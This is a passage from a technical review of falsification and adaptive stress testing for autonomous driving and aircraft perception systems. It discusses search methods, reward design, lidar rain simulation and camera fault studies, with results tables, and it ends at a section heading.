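They reduced the pictures to three numbers between 0 and 1: the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. A program turned each combination into a picture of a car on a desert road. They spread 1,000 sample points evenly over this space and tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. Inception-v3 recognised the car in more pictures than AlexNet, which tended to miss cars in the middle of the road but recognised those in either lane. This suggested that AlexNet's training data included too few examples of cars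 in the middle of the road.

Dreossi and colleagues interpolated the results to predict each network's output between the sample points. On 300 further pictures, the predicted output differed from the actual output 8.7 percent of the time for AlexNet and 17.3 percent for Inception-v3. These figures measure the interpolation's error, not how often the networks missed a car.

They then took a point from the region of uncertainty, with a starting speed of 25 mph and a distance of 40 metres, and paired it with a dark picture of a car in the middle of the road, which AlexNet was likely to miss. In a simulation of the whole system, the moving car crashed, with a robustness of −24.60. The simulation let the distance become negative, so this value means the car ended up 24.6 metres beyond the obstacle. Two other combinations gave −23.86 and −24.38. Three more candidates were harmless, with robustness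 between 7.40 and 9.93.

In one of the crashes, just moving the obstacle to the side of the picture raised the robustness from −23.86 to 9.09. The sampling also found an isolated miss by Inception-v3, but it was harmless because the system doesn't use the camera at the corresponding distance of 4.88 metres.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Both networks are outdated, and the pictures were simple composites. Each check paired a starting condition with a single picture, which gives little evidence of whether a miss would persist as the car approached. The simulated braking system also had weaknesses. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 25 mph needs only about 8 metres to stop, so radar with a 30-metre range should have been enough to prevent the first crash.

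In a second study, Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network to detect cows in a driving simulator. The network reached 95 percent accuracy on its validation images. They again sampled combinations of three parameters, this time the cow's position, its rotation and the strength of the red colour channel. Most of the misclassified images they tried in simulation led to a collision with the cow.

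### Scenic and VerifAI

Dreossi and colleagues had to connect their picture space to the car's starting conditions by hand. Scenic and VerifAI, two 2019 tools that Dreossi and Seshia helped develop, automate much of this work. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes with some details left open. An engineer might specify a car 20 to 40 metres ahead, turned up to 5 degrees from the direction of the lane, and Scenic generates specific scenes that fit. VerifAI sends these scenes to a simulator, computes the robustness of each run and uses that value to choose the next scene. It offers several search methods, including random sampling, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation, and stores the counterexamples for later analysis.

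In 2020, Fremont and colleagues used both tools on an experimental Boeing system in which a neural network tracks the runway centreline from camera images while an aircraft taxis. They described the runway scenes in Scenic and ran them in a flight simulator. With VerifAI, they found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. They then analysed the causes and retrained the network, which eliminated several of the failures.

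*Paracosm* (2019) describes another language for programming test environments. Each of its three case studies, one of which involves a jaywalking pedestrian, took at most 70 lines of code.

### Does search beat random testing?

A guided search is worth the trouble only if it finds more failures than random testing with the same budget. Bernhard compared the two with perception in the loop. A simulated car used YOLOv5, a neural network for detecting objects, to find pedestrians in camera images, and braked when it detected one. There were eight scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus. The search could vary rain, fog, the sun's position, and the pedestrian's position, speed, appearance and way of walking. Each method had 1,000 runs per scenario:

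| Method | Failures in 8,000 runs | Failures in one left-turn scenario | Scenarios with no failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 13 | 0 | 4 |
| Pair-wise testing | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Evolutionary search | 298 | 91 | 0 |
| Surrogate: linear regression | 193 | 38 | 1 |
| Surrogate: Gaussian process | 234 | 38 | 0 |
| Surrogate: neural network | 339 | 38 | 0 |

Pair-wise testing follows a fixed plan that covers every combination of two settings, and it did no better than random testing. Every guided search found at least 14 times as many failures as random testing, an advantage large enough to be convincing overall. Bernhard apparently ran each search only once per scenario, though, so small differences between the guided methods mean little. In one scenario, evolutionary search needed more than three times as many runs as random testing to find its first two failures. The comparison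 is based on the number of runs rather than hours, and it excludes the time spent training the surrogates.

The left-turn scenario shows how the choice of optimiser affects the result. In 80 of the 91 failures from evolutionary search, the sun stood 0.47 degrees above the horizon. At that height there was little daylight, but the simulator hadn't yet switched on the lights that made the pedestrian visible after sunset. The range of sun heights that caused these failures was only about one degree wide. The surrogates fitted a smooth function over it and mostly missed it. Evolutionary search found it and then kept changing the other settings, which produced many failures with the same cause.

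Other comparisons are less favourable to search or harder to interpret. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated an experiment in which reinforcement learning combined with many-objective search had outperformed random testing. The advantage disappeared once they removed a distortion caused by how the original study measured collisions. They then redesigned the learning agent, and the new version beat random testing.

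*TESTNAV* (2026) searches combinations of input perturbations for the best trade-offs between degrading a system's performance and leaving its input intact. In one test, its many-objective search scored 0.704 on a measure of how quickly a method finds all of these trade-offs, compared with 0.510 for random testing and 0.557 for a greedy search that always moved to the best neighbouring combination. The greedy search may have gained so little over random testing because such searches can easily get stuck.

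Much of the other recent evidence comes from comparing search tools with each other. Sorokin and colleagues include no random-testing baseline, and "random" in their paper refers to a random choice between simulators. ARCH-COMP is an annual competition in which falsification tools are tested on the same problems. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that the tools in the 2024 competition found counterexamples at nearly the same rate but differed considerably in how many simulations they needed.

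Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model as the optimiser on these problems. The model was given the names of the inputs and outputs and the earlier results, and it needed fewer simulations than existing tools on 14 of 21 requirements. On six, it typically found a counterexample in the first simulation. This is less surprising when an input's name suggests what to try, as "throttle" does for the speed limit of 120. The conditions that make a detector miss a pedestrian may be much harder to guess from names.

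The competition results provide little evidence about perception, because none of the problems in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) takes camera or lidar data as input. Some competition problems are also easy. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* leaves out problems from the 2023 competition that random search could solve more than half the time within 75 runs. Guided search can improve little on random search for such problems. It has more room to help in Bernhard's scenarios, where random testing found a failure in only about one run in 600.

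### How parameters and ranges shape the result

A search can find only failures that its parameters can express. Dreossi and colleagues used three numbers for their road pictures, so their search couldn't find failures caused by an unusual trailer or a dirty lens. Searching the internal coordinates of an image generator allows more variety, but only within the range of images the generator can produce. According to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), users of simulation-based methods generally choose the parameters themselves rather than deriving them directly from crash records.

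The ranges matter just as much. Bernhard let the sun's height vary from −20 to 90 degrees, but in Germany the sun never rises above about 66 degrees, so more than a fifth of that range never occurs there. A random draw from the full range lands in the dangerous one-degree strip less than 1 percent of the time. With a range of 0 to 5 degrees, it would land there 20 percent of the time, and random testing would probably have looked much better. With a range of 10 to 90 degrees, no method could have found the strip. The share of random runs that fail therefore depends on the chosen range and does not estimate how often the car would fail on the road.

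The definition of failure affects the count too. In the lane-change scenario of Sorokin and colleagues, a run fails if the car comes within half a metre of another vehicle or ends up more than 2 metres from its goal. Bernhard divides the shortest time to collision during a run by one plus the number of false detections, and counts the run as a failure if the result is 0.1 seconds or less. A car whose shortest time to collision was one second therefore fails if its detector reported nine pedestrians who weren't there.

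## How does adaptive stress testing find likely failures?

Adaptive stress testing (AST), described by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, looks for the most likely failure under the disturbance model, whereas falsification accepts any counterexample, however improbable. AST also chooses disturbances one time step at a time, so each choice can depend on what has happened so far in the run.

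### The tester as a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward at each step, and learns which actions bring the highest total reward. A developer might train a driving program this way by rewarding safe progress. In AST, the agent is the tester, its actions are disturbances, and the car is part of the environment it acts on. The agent receives the most reward when the car fails under likely disturbances.

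The mathematical framework is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A run goes as follows:

1. The simulator starts in a given state, such as a car approaching a crosswalk.
2. The agent observes the state s and chooses a disturbance x, such as an error of half a metre in a pedestrian's perceived position.
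3. The simulator applies the disturbance, the driving software reacts, and the world moves to its next state.
4. The simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
5. The agent receives its reward. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the car fails or time runs out.

The reward has three cases:

- 0 when the run reaches a failure
- log p(x | s) for each step along the way
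- −α when time runs out without a failure

A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive. Each disturbance therefore lowers the agent's reward, and less likely disturbances lower it more. A disturbance with probability 0.5 lowers the reward by about 0.7, and one with probability 0.001 lowers it by about 6.9.

### From step rewards to the probability of a sequence

The logarithms make the total reward match the probability of the whole sequence, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers inside them:

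log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T) = log [p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T)]

If the disturbances are independent, the product in brackets is the probability of the sequence. The logarithm increases with that probability, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most probable one.

If the disturbances depend on each other, each factor has to take account of the earlier ones:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

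The reward log p(x | s) still works in this case if the state s records the past events that affect the probability of x, such as whether the detector missed the obstacle in the previous frame. In the braking example, 14 misses in a row violated the requirement. If the model treats frames as independent, with a miss rate of 5 percent, the total reward for this sequence is 14 × log 0.05 = −41.9. If a miss follows a miss with probability 0.9, the total is log 0.05 + 13 × log 0.9 = −4.4.

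Suppose a pedestrian's sudden turn can also cause the car to fail, and this failure scores −20. With the independent model, AST would rank the pedestrian's turn as the likelier failure. But if misses actually persist, the missed detections are about six million times more likely than the turn.

### Choosing the penalty

The penalty α for ending without a failure must outweigh the score lost through unlikely disturbances. Suppose the best failing path scores −60 and a harmless path scores −5 before the penalty. The failing path scores higher only if −60 is greater than −5 − α, so α must exceed 55. With α = 40, the harmless path scores −45, and the agent learns to choose that path.

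A penalty just above 55 is enough only if the agent can produce the failure reliably. Early in training, it often loses points for unlikely disturbances without causing a crash. If the disturbances in each attempt lower the score by 60 and one attempt in ten causes a crash, the average score is −60 − 0.9α. This is better than −5 − α only if α exceeds 550. Engineers also don't know the score of the best failing path in advance, so they usually set a very large penalty. For example, *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) used 100,000.

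### Guiding the search by distance

A constant penalty gives the agent no sign of how close a harmless run came to failure. The step rewards don't help either. Koren and Kochenderfer note that a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, so rewarding likely ones can lead the agent away from failures. Many versions of AST therefore make the final penalty depend on distance:

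final penalty = −α − β × distance

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), which presented the first version for driving, set α to 10,000 and β to 1,000 per metre. The penalty was 12,000 for a run that ended with a pedestrian 2 metres from the car and 20,000 for one that ended at 10 metres.

The distance term applies only to runs without a failure, so if α is large it doesn't change which failure scores best, but it can change which one the agent finds. Koren and colleagues measured the distance at the end of the run. By that measure, a car that misses a pedestrian by 10 centimetres and drives on for 20 metres looks safer than one that stops 2 metres away. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using the closest approach during the run. Even with that measure, the agent may use its runs to steer pedestrians towards the car when a few missed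 detections would cause a more likely failure.

Lee and colleagues used the distance alone as the penalty, without a separate α, so the choice of units can change which path scores higher. If the harmless path above misses by 30 metres, its total is −35 when distance is measured in metres, which is higher than the failure's −60, but about −103 when it is measured in feet, which is lower.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) also allows a hint to be added to the score at every step. Because these hints add to the scores of failing runs too, the highest-scoring failure may not be the most likely one.

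### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search stores the runs it has tried as a tree, in which each branch is a disturbance and each node is the situation after it. One iteration has four stages:

1. Starting from the root, the search follows existing branches that look promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a situation outside the tree, it adds a node.
3. It completes the run with randomly drawn disturbances.
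4. It uses the run's total reward to update the average for every branch it followed.

At each node, the search picks the branch with the highest value of

Q + c × √(log N / n)

where Q is the average total reward from that point on, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has tried the branch, and c sets the weight of exploration. Suppose a node has had 100 visits and c is 100. A branch with an average of −70 after 80 tries gets −46, while one with an average of −90 after 5 tries gets 6. The search follows the second branch despite its lower average, because five tries are weak evidence.

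When disturbances are continuous, every random draw creates a new branch, so the search would never return to an old one. Progressive widening solves this by adding a branch only while the node has fewer than k × N^w branches, where N is the number of visits to the node. With Lee and colleagues' values of k = 0.5 and w = 0.85, a node has about 25 branches after 100 visits and about 177 after 1,000.

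Computing time grows in proportion to the number of iterations, since each one simulates a complete run. Lee and colleagues used 2,000 iterations for each two-aircraft search. Bernhard's simulations with a camera detector typically take about 30 seconds per run, and at that speed 2,000 iterations would take nearly 17 hours.

### Random seeds and the origin in aviation

Lee and colleagues first used AST to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only a compiled program and couldn't read or set its internal state. A tree search must return to earlier situations, so they made this possible by controlling the simulator's random numbers.

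A simulator's random number generator produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. At each step the agent chooses a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. The search can return to an earlier situation by replaying the same seeds from the beginning, so the list of seeds can be used in place of the hidden state. This works only if all randomness comes from the generator. The agent also can't make fine adjustments to a disturbance, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances.

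The disturbances in these tests were the pilots' own manoeuvres, which the simulator drew from a statistical model of US radar data. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. In some of the three-aircraft failures, all the aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which suggests the search found failures that mattered to them.

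Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators with the same seeds and rewarded failures that occurred in only one of them. Over 2,700 encounters in each direction, they found 28 near collisions with ACAS X that its predecessor TCAS avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. Developers could use the same method to check whether a new version of a driving system has introduced failures.

### Deep reinforcement learning and the first driving tests

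Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network, the policy, which takes in the state and outputs a probability distribution over the next disturbance. The agent simulates a batch of runs and estimates which disturbances led to a higher total reward than expected. It then adjusts the network to make those disturbances more likely. Common algorithms limit each adjustment, because a large change after an unrepresentative batch can ruin the policy. If the simulator doesn't expose its state, a recurrent network can use a memory of earlier steps instead.

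A policy can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones and can adjust a disturbance gradually. Corso and colleagues add that it handles randomness the agent doesn't control and needs only a simulator that can restart and step forward. However, it may need many simulations, and its training can be complex and fragile.

The 2019 driving study compared both methods on a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The agent controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the position and speed that the car perceived. The simple driving model ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road.

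| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Score, tree search | Score, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from lane centre | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from lane centre | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues report step counts for tree search 100 times higher than these, because they multiplied the average count for one search by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. From the higher counts, they conclude that deep learning needed less than 1 percent as many steps. Deep learning's advantage over a single tree search is much smaller, and in one scenario tree search reached a collision sooner. Deep learning found better-scoring failures in all three scenarios, but it also received the simulator's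 state, which tree search did not use.

In two scenarios the pedestrian was to blame for the crash, so engineers had nothing to fix. The other crash revealed a weakness in the car, which reacted too late to someone approaching from the kerb. The deep learning solutions used very little sensor noise, so perception errors probably didn't cause these crashes. Delecki and colleagues later applied adaptive stress testing to perception, using random seeds to control simulated rain in lidar data.

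### Long runs and slow simulators

Long runs are difficult because the agent may never find a failure to learn from. Go-Explore, an algorithm developed for video games, stores the situations it has reached and the disturbances that led to each. It picks a situation, favouring promising and rarely used ones, replays the disturbances that led to it and explores from there. Koren and Kochenderfer compared it with deep learning and tree search at the crosswalk. With a distance term, all three methods found failures. Without one, deep learning found none in runs of 50 steps, and neither deep learning nor tree search found any in runs of 100 steps. Go-Explore found failures in every case, although tree search found more likely ones in the 50-step runs.

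They then improved each failure with the backward algorithm, which trains a policy from an existing example. Training starts near the end of the failing run, where only a few more disturbances are needed for a crash. The starting point then moves back in stages to the beginning. Random variation during training lets the policy find a more likely route to failure than the one in the example.

The same algorithm can reduce the use of a slow simulator. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first found a failure in a simple simulator and then used it as the example for training in a detailed one. They tested this on four differences between simulators:

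| What the simple simulator changed | Simple steps | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Detailed steps, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Rounded values | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No object tracker | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| No lidar perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

Starting from the policy trained in the simple simulator further reduced the steps needed in the detailed simulator in the first three cases, to as few as 2,750. In other trials, this approach found no failure, although training from scratch did. The method also saves time only if simple steps are much faster than detailed ones. Without the tracker, for example, it replaced 26,200 detailed steps with 112,000 simple ones, so a simple step would have to take less than about a quarter as long as a detailed one. In NVIDIA's detailed driving simulator, the method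 found a failure after 4,060 steps and 10 hours, but the car still used the simple driving model.

Some systems produce output only after they receive their whole input. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, tested software that predicts an aircraft's path from a complete list of waypoints. The agent chose the waypoints one at a time, but the software ran only after the list was complete, which avoided unnecessary runs of a program that takes a lot of computation. The agent also received its reward only at the end.

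Fewer decisions can also make the disturbances more realistic. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, let an agent steer several ships towards a ship with a collision-avoidance system. Earlier agents adjusted a ship's movement at short, fixed intervals, which could produce implausible manoeuvres. In the newer method, a steered ship gets a new waypoint only after reaching the previous one, and every waypoint must bring it closer to its destination.

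### Is the result really the most likely failure?

AST returns the best-scoring failure it has found, which may not be the most likely one that exists. In one of Koren and Kochenderfer's tests, the average disturbances were enough to cause a crash, so the best possible score was 0. After 100 iterations, none of the three methods had found a failure that scored close to 0. The backward algorithm then improved the score of every failure they had found, bringing two of the three close to 0.

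The actual most likely failure limits how likely any other failure can be, as Koren and colleagues write. A search that stops early gives no such limit, because it may have missed a likelier failure. They acknowledge that AST can settle on a local optimum.

The score may also measure likelihood incorrectly. The 2019 driving study replaced log p(x) with −log(1 + M), where M is roughly the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and the average. This substitute gives −2.4 to a run with one disturbance of 10 standard deviations and −6.9 to a run with ten disturbances of 1 standard deviation each, so it ranks the single extreme disturbance higher. Under the study's normal distribution, the ten mild disturbances are far more likely, with a log-likelihood of −5 relative to an undisturbed run, compared with −50 for the single extreme one. Koren and Kochenderfer's later version uses −M,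 which gives both runs −10.

Even a correctly calculated score is only as accurate as the disturbance model. In some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found, a pilot suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft. They judged these cases to be even rarer than their model implied, because the model left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots earlier.

The likelihood of one failing path doesn't give the total probability of failure either, as the example with six disturbance sequences showed. A path's probability also depends on how finely the simulator divides time. If an ordinary disturbance has a probability of 0.9 at each step, an uneventful run has a probability of 0.5 percent over 50 steps and 0.003 percent over 100 steps.

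The share of searches that find a failure can't be used as the failure probability, because the agent is trying to cause failures. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in 18 percent of their two-aircraft encounters. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated nearly six million encounters from the same statistical model without searching for failures, a later ACAS X prototype had a near-collision probability of about 1 in 5,700.

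## What has adaptive stress testing found in lidar and camera perception?

Adaptive stress testing of a detector requires a search that disturbs the sensor data and a likelihood for each disturbance. A lidar sweep contains tens of thousands of points, so the search can't set each one separately. It needs a model that turns a few choices into a complete disturbance, such as the effect of rain on the whole scan.

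### Weather as a disturbance

Fog, snow and rain degrade lidar by scattering its light and blocking its view, as Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues (2023) describe in *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions*. Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, present a program that turns a scan recorded in clear weather into a rainy one. It takes a rain rate in millimetres per hour and treats each lidar point as follows:

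1. It computes how much light the object returns, ρ × e^(−2αR) / R², where ρ is the object's reflectivity, R is its distance and α is the rate at which rain weakens the beam. The 2 is there because the light travels to the object and back.
2. It places large raindrops at random in the beam and computes how much light each one returns.
3. If neither the object nor any drop returns enough light for the lidar to detect, the point disappears.
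4. If a drop returns more light than the object, the point moves to the drop's position and becomes a false return.
5. Otherwise the point stays, with some random noise added to its distance.

For a lidar with a nominal range of 120 metres, LISA discards any return weaker than 0.9/120². Rain of 30 mm per hour gives an extinction coefficient α of roughly 0.003 per metre. An object 60 metres away then needs a reflectivity of about 0.32 to be visible, up from 0.23 in clear weather, and beyond about 95 metres even a surface with a reflectivity of 1 disappears. The distance noise is only a few centimetres. Kilic and colleagues conclude that missing points contribute most to missed detections.

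Snow has a similar effect, with more false returns close to the sensor. Fog droplets are too small and dense to place one by one, so LISA models fog only as a weaker beam and distance noise.

Camera models edit the image instead. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, estimate each pixel's distance d and let a fraction e^(−0.06sd) of its light through the fog, where s is the fog's intensity from 0 to 1. At full intensity, 5 percent of the light from a car 50 metres away reaches the camera. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, draw raindrops on the lens as streaks of random length, angle and transparency. They also model blur, overexposure and colour noise. Neither study assigns a likelihood to its edits.

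### Fifteen missing points

Delecki and colleagues adapted AST to lidar perception by replaying recorded drives and disturbing each sweep before it reached the software. As in the aircraft tests, a tree search picked random seeds, and each seed produced a disturbance with a known likelihood. The software used PointPillars, a neural network that groups lidar points into vertical columns and then detects objects. AB3DMOT linked the detections into tracks, and CoverNet predicted each vehicle's path by choosing from a fixed set of candidates.

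In their first test, the search could only remove points from one hand-picked vehicle, which was turning left and passing partly out of view. Each point had a probability of 0.1 of disappearing, independently of the others. The probability of removing a particular set of n points out of m was therefore

0.1ⁿ × 0.9^(m − n)

Each additional missing point makes a set of missing points nine times less likely, so the most likely failure is the one with the fewest. The search left the first sweeps untouched and then removed 15 points from the front of the vehicle in a single sweep. The detector got the vehicle's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and CoverNet predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way.

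Delecki and colleagues compared this with Iterative Salience Occlusion, an adversarial attack that uses the detector's internal features to find the points that matter most and removes them until detection fails. The attack removed 112 points over the whole sequence, and the detector never found the vehicle. Under the simple model above, 97 extra missing points make a sequence about 10⁹² times less likely.

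But that model represents real occlusion poorly, because it removes each point independently. If the vehicle reflects 150 points, the model removes 15 of them in an average sweep, so the failure is unusual because the 15 lost points all come from the same part of the vehicle. When a lamppost or another car blocks the view, neighbouring points do disappear together, and the model makes this far too improbable.

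### Simulated rain in 123 scenes

For the main experiment, Delecki and colleagues used LISA to add rain to 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long. The heavy-rain tests used rates of 20, 30 and 40 mm per hour, and the light-rain tests used 5, 10 and 15. Tracking failed if the software lost a vehicle's track or misplaced the vehicle by more than 2 metres. Prediction failed if the end points of CoverNet's five most confident paths were all more than 15 metres from where the vehicle went. Errors that also occurred without rain didn't count as failures.

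AST and random search each had up to 2,000 iterations per scene:

| Method | Failures counted | Scenes with a failure | Average observations up to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion attack | Tracking and prediction | 69.1% | 5.8 |
| Random search, heavy rain | Tracking and prediction | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| AST, heavy rain | Tracking and prediction | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Random search, light rain | Tracking and prediction | 22.1% | 13.9 |
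| AST, light rain | Tracking and prediction | 31.7% | 8.6 |
| Random search, light rain | Prediction only | 21.9% | 16.5 |
| AST, light rain | Prediction only | 29.3% | 9.5 |

These percentages are not failure probabilities, because for random search a scene counts even if only one run in 2,000 fails.

When the rain increased from 15 to 40 mm per hour, the share of scenes in which random search found failures rose only from 22.1 to 25.1 percent, while the share for AST rose from 31.7 to 51.2 percent. Ordinary noise seems to break tracking in few additional scenes when the rain gets heavier, but a search can find many more harmful patterns. Random testing alone would have suggested that the software handles the heavier rain almost as well as the lighter rain.

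AST's advantage over random search was smaller in light rain, with 39 scenes compared with about 27. AST also averaged 90 minutes per scene, while random search averaged 60. Random search could have completed about 3,000 runs in 90 minutes, but the 1,000 extra runs would probably not have doubled its failures in heavy rain.

The attack found the most failures, but it needs access to the detector's internals, took 200 minutes per scene and removes points in a pattern that no weather would produce. It removed about 8 percent of the points on the failing vehicle. The figures for rain are all below 0.1 percent, or less than one point on a vehicle with 1,000 points. Either many of the rain failures came from changes outside the vehicle's outline, or the published figures are fractions rather than percentages.

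When both kinds of failure counted, every failure was a tracking failure, because poor detections broke the track before a wrong prediction could develop. The attack found no prediction failures. AST found some when it ignored tracking failures, and they were generally more likely than those found by random search. In one scene, the test vehicle was waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left began to drive straight ahead. Simulated rain made that vehicle appear to be turning into the test vehicle's lane, an error that could cause needless hard braking.

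### Wrong estimates without a crash

These tests are open loop because the test vehicle's movements in a recorded drive are fixed. If the software loses a track, the recorded car can't brake late or crash as a result, so the failures the tests find are errors in the software's estimates. Delecki and colleagues chose the 2-metre and 15-metre limits themselves, and write that manufacturers and policy makers should set them in practice.

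The limits don't depend on where a vehicle is, so an error of 2 metres counts the same for a car directly ahead as for one on the far side of a junction. Wang and colleagues' distorted boxes usually did no harm in closed-loop simulations, so many of the tracking failures might be harmless too. A replay can also miss danger, because it can't show what happens after the car reacts to an error. But it uses real lidar data and doesn't require simulating a drive.

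### An aircraft steered by camera

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tested a camera system in closed loop. A simulated Cessna taxied at 5 m/s while a neural network steered it, using one image per second from a camera on the wing. The system failed if the aircraft strayed more than 10 metres from the centreline. In 400 simulations without disturbances, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

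The network received grey images of only 8 by 16 pixels, but that is still too many pixels for a tree search to set individually. At each step, the search instead chose a steering direction, left or right, and a limit δ on how much any pixel could change. Marabou, a tool for verifying neural networks, then looked for the pattern of pixel changes within that limit that shifted the steering most that way. This step requires the network's weights, so only the simulator remained a black box.

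With disturbances limited to 0.027 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the search found no failure, but with a limit of 0.028 it found one. With a limit of 0.04, pushing the aircraft left at every step caused a failure. With 0.035 that didn't work, but the search found that turning the aircraft right first and then sharply left did. When the search could also choose weaker disturbances, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway.

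The failures also indicated that the network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. Julian and colleagues checked this by applying the same disturbance strategy from different starting points along the taxiway, and the aircraft reached the edge only when it crossed between dashes.

The likelihoods are less convincing. In one test at a limit of 0.035, the search had two possible disturbances per step and found a failure with a log-likelihood of −148. In another, it had those two plus four more, and found a failure with a log-likelihood of −250. The second search therefore missed a likelier failure that was available to it.

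The scores also depend only on the size of the disturbance, which Julian and colleagues assumed to be normally distributed, and not on how rare its pattern is. When the researchers replaced Marabou's pattern with the most harmful of 5,000 random ones at each step, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres with disturbances limited to 0.035. Random noise of that size was therefore harmless in this test, and the failures needed patterns much like those of an adversarial attack. The researchers suggest testing skid marks and reflective puddles as disturbances in future work.

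### Learning the noise from perception

A perception error model can also serve as the disturbance model. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, a project sponsored by the insurer Allstate, propose training a neural network on the errors that perception software makes in a simulator. Given a traffic situation, the network outputs a mixture of normal distributions for the errors in perceived positions and speeds. AST then searches over errors drawn from this mixture.

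They tested a simple driver model in six scenarios, with 1,000 runs per method and five repetitions:

| Scenario | Failed runs, random | Failed runs, tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 0.5% | 34.1% |
| Turning at a T-junction, head-on | 3.2% | 17.1% |
| Turning left at a T-junction | 10.6% | 74.9% |
| Stopping on a highway | 2.2% | 8.6% |
| Merging onto a highway | 0.2% | 10.1% |
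| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 18.9% | 69.7% |

Tree search produced more failures than random runs in every scenario, but the results varied widely between repetitions. For highway merging, the standard deviation was 16 percentage points, which was larger than the average. The failures that tree search found were also not always more likely. In the head-on turn, the best failure from random runs had a higher average log-likelihood (−24, compared with −33 for tree search), though the difference is small relative to the variation.

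Unlike the lidar replays, these runs are closed loop and end in collisions. However, the simulator is two-dimensional, and Moss and colleagues checked the learned model only against normally distributed noise they added themselves. The network could recover that known distribution, but this doesn't show that it can capture a real detector's errors. The network also takes only positions and speeds as input, with no record of earlier errors, so it can't reproduce errors that persist from frame to frame.

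### Camera and lidar together

Many vehicles combine several sensors so that one can compensate for another. Tian and colleagues tested how well this works in Apollo, which combines camera and lidar data. They modelled 16 kinds of camera fault and 8 kinds of lidar fault, and generated 100 traffic scenarios for each. An evolutionary search varied the details of the fault to bring the car closer to a collision and further from its normal path. Violations included collisions, running a red light and failing to reach the destination, and counted only if the car handled the same scenario correctly without the fault.

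Apollo handled many camera problems. Mist on the lens caused an average of 0.2 violations per 100 scenarios, raindrops 10.2, blur 25 and overexposure 28.1. Lidar problems caused many more, with an average of 85.8 from rain, snow or mud on the sensor and 65.7 from strong light. The camera evidently couldn't replace the distance measurements that Apollo relies on to avoid obstacles.

When a camera's white-balance fault gave the image a reddish tint, Apollo misidentified green traffic lights as red and stopped at the intersection. When the tint was yellowish, it misidentified yellow lights as green and drove through.

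With the same number of tests, the search found more violations than choosing the fault's details at random. On a real vehicle running Apollo, Tian and colleagues reproduced between 60 and 92 percent of a sample of violations on average, depending on the fault. But their search doesn't use likelihoods, so it is falsification rather than AST. It also mixes weather with component faults (broken lenses and displaced sensors), which are outside the scope of ISO 21448.

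The results depend heavily on how the disturbance is modelled. With the same scenarios and search, brightened images from an earlier benchmark caused 9.6 violations, about a third as many as Tian and colleagues' model of overexposure.

### Comparison with fixed sweeps

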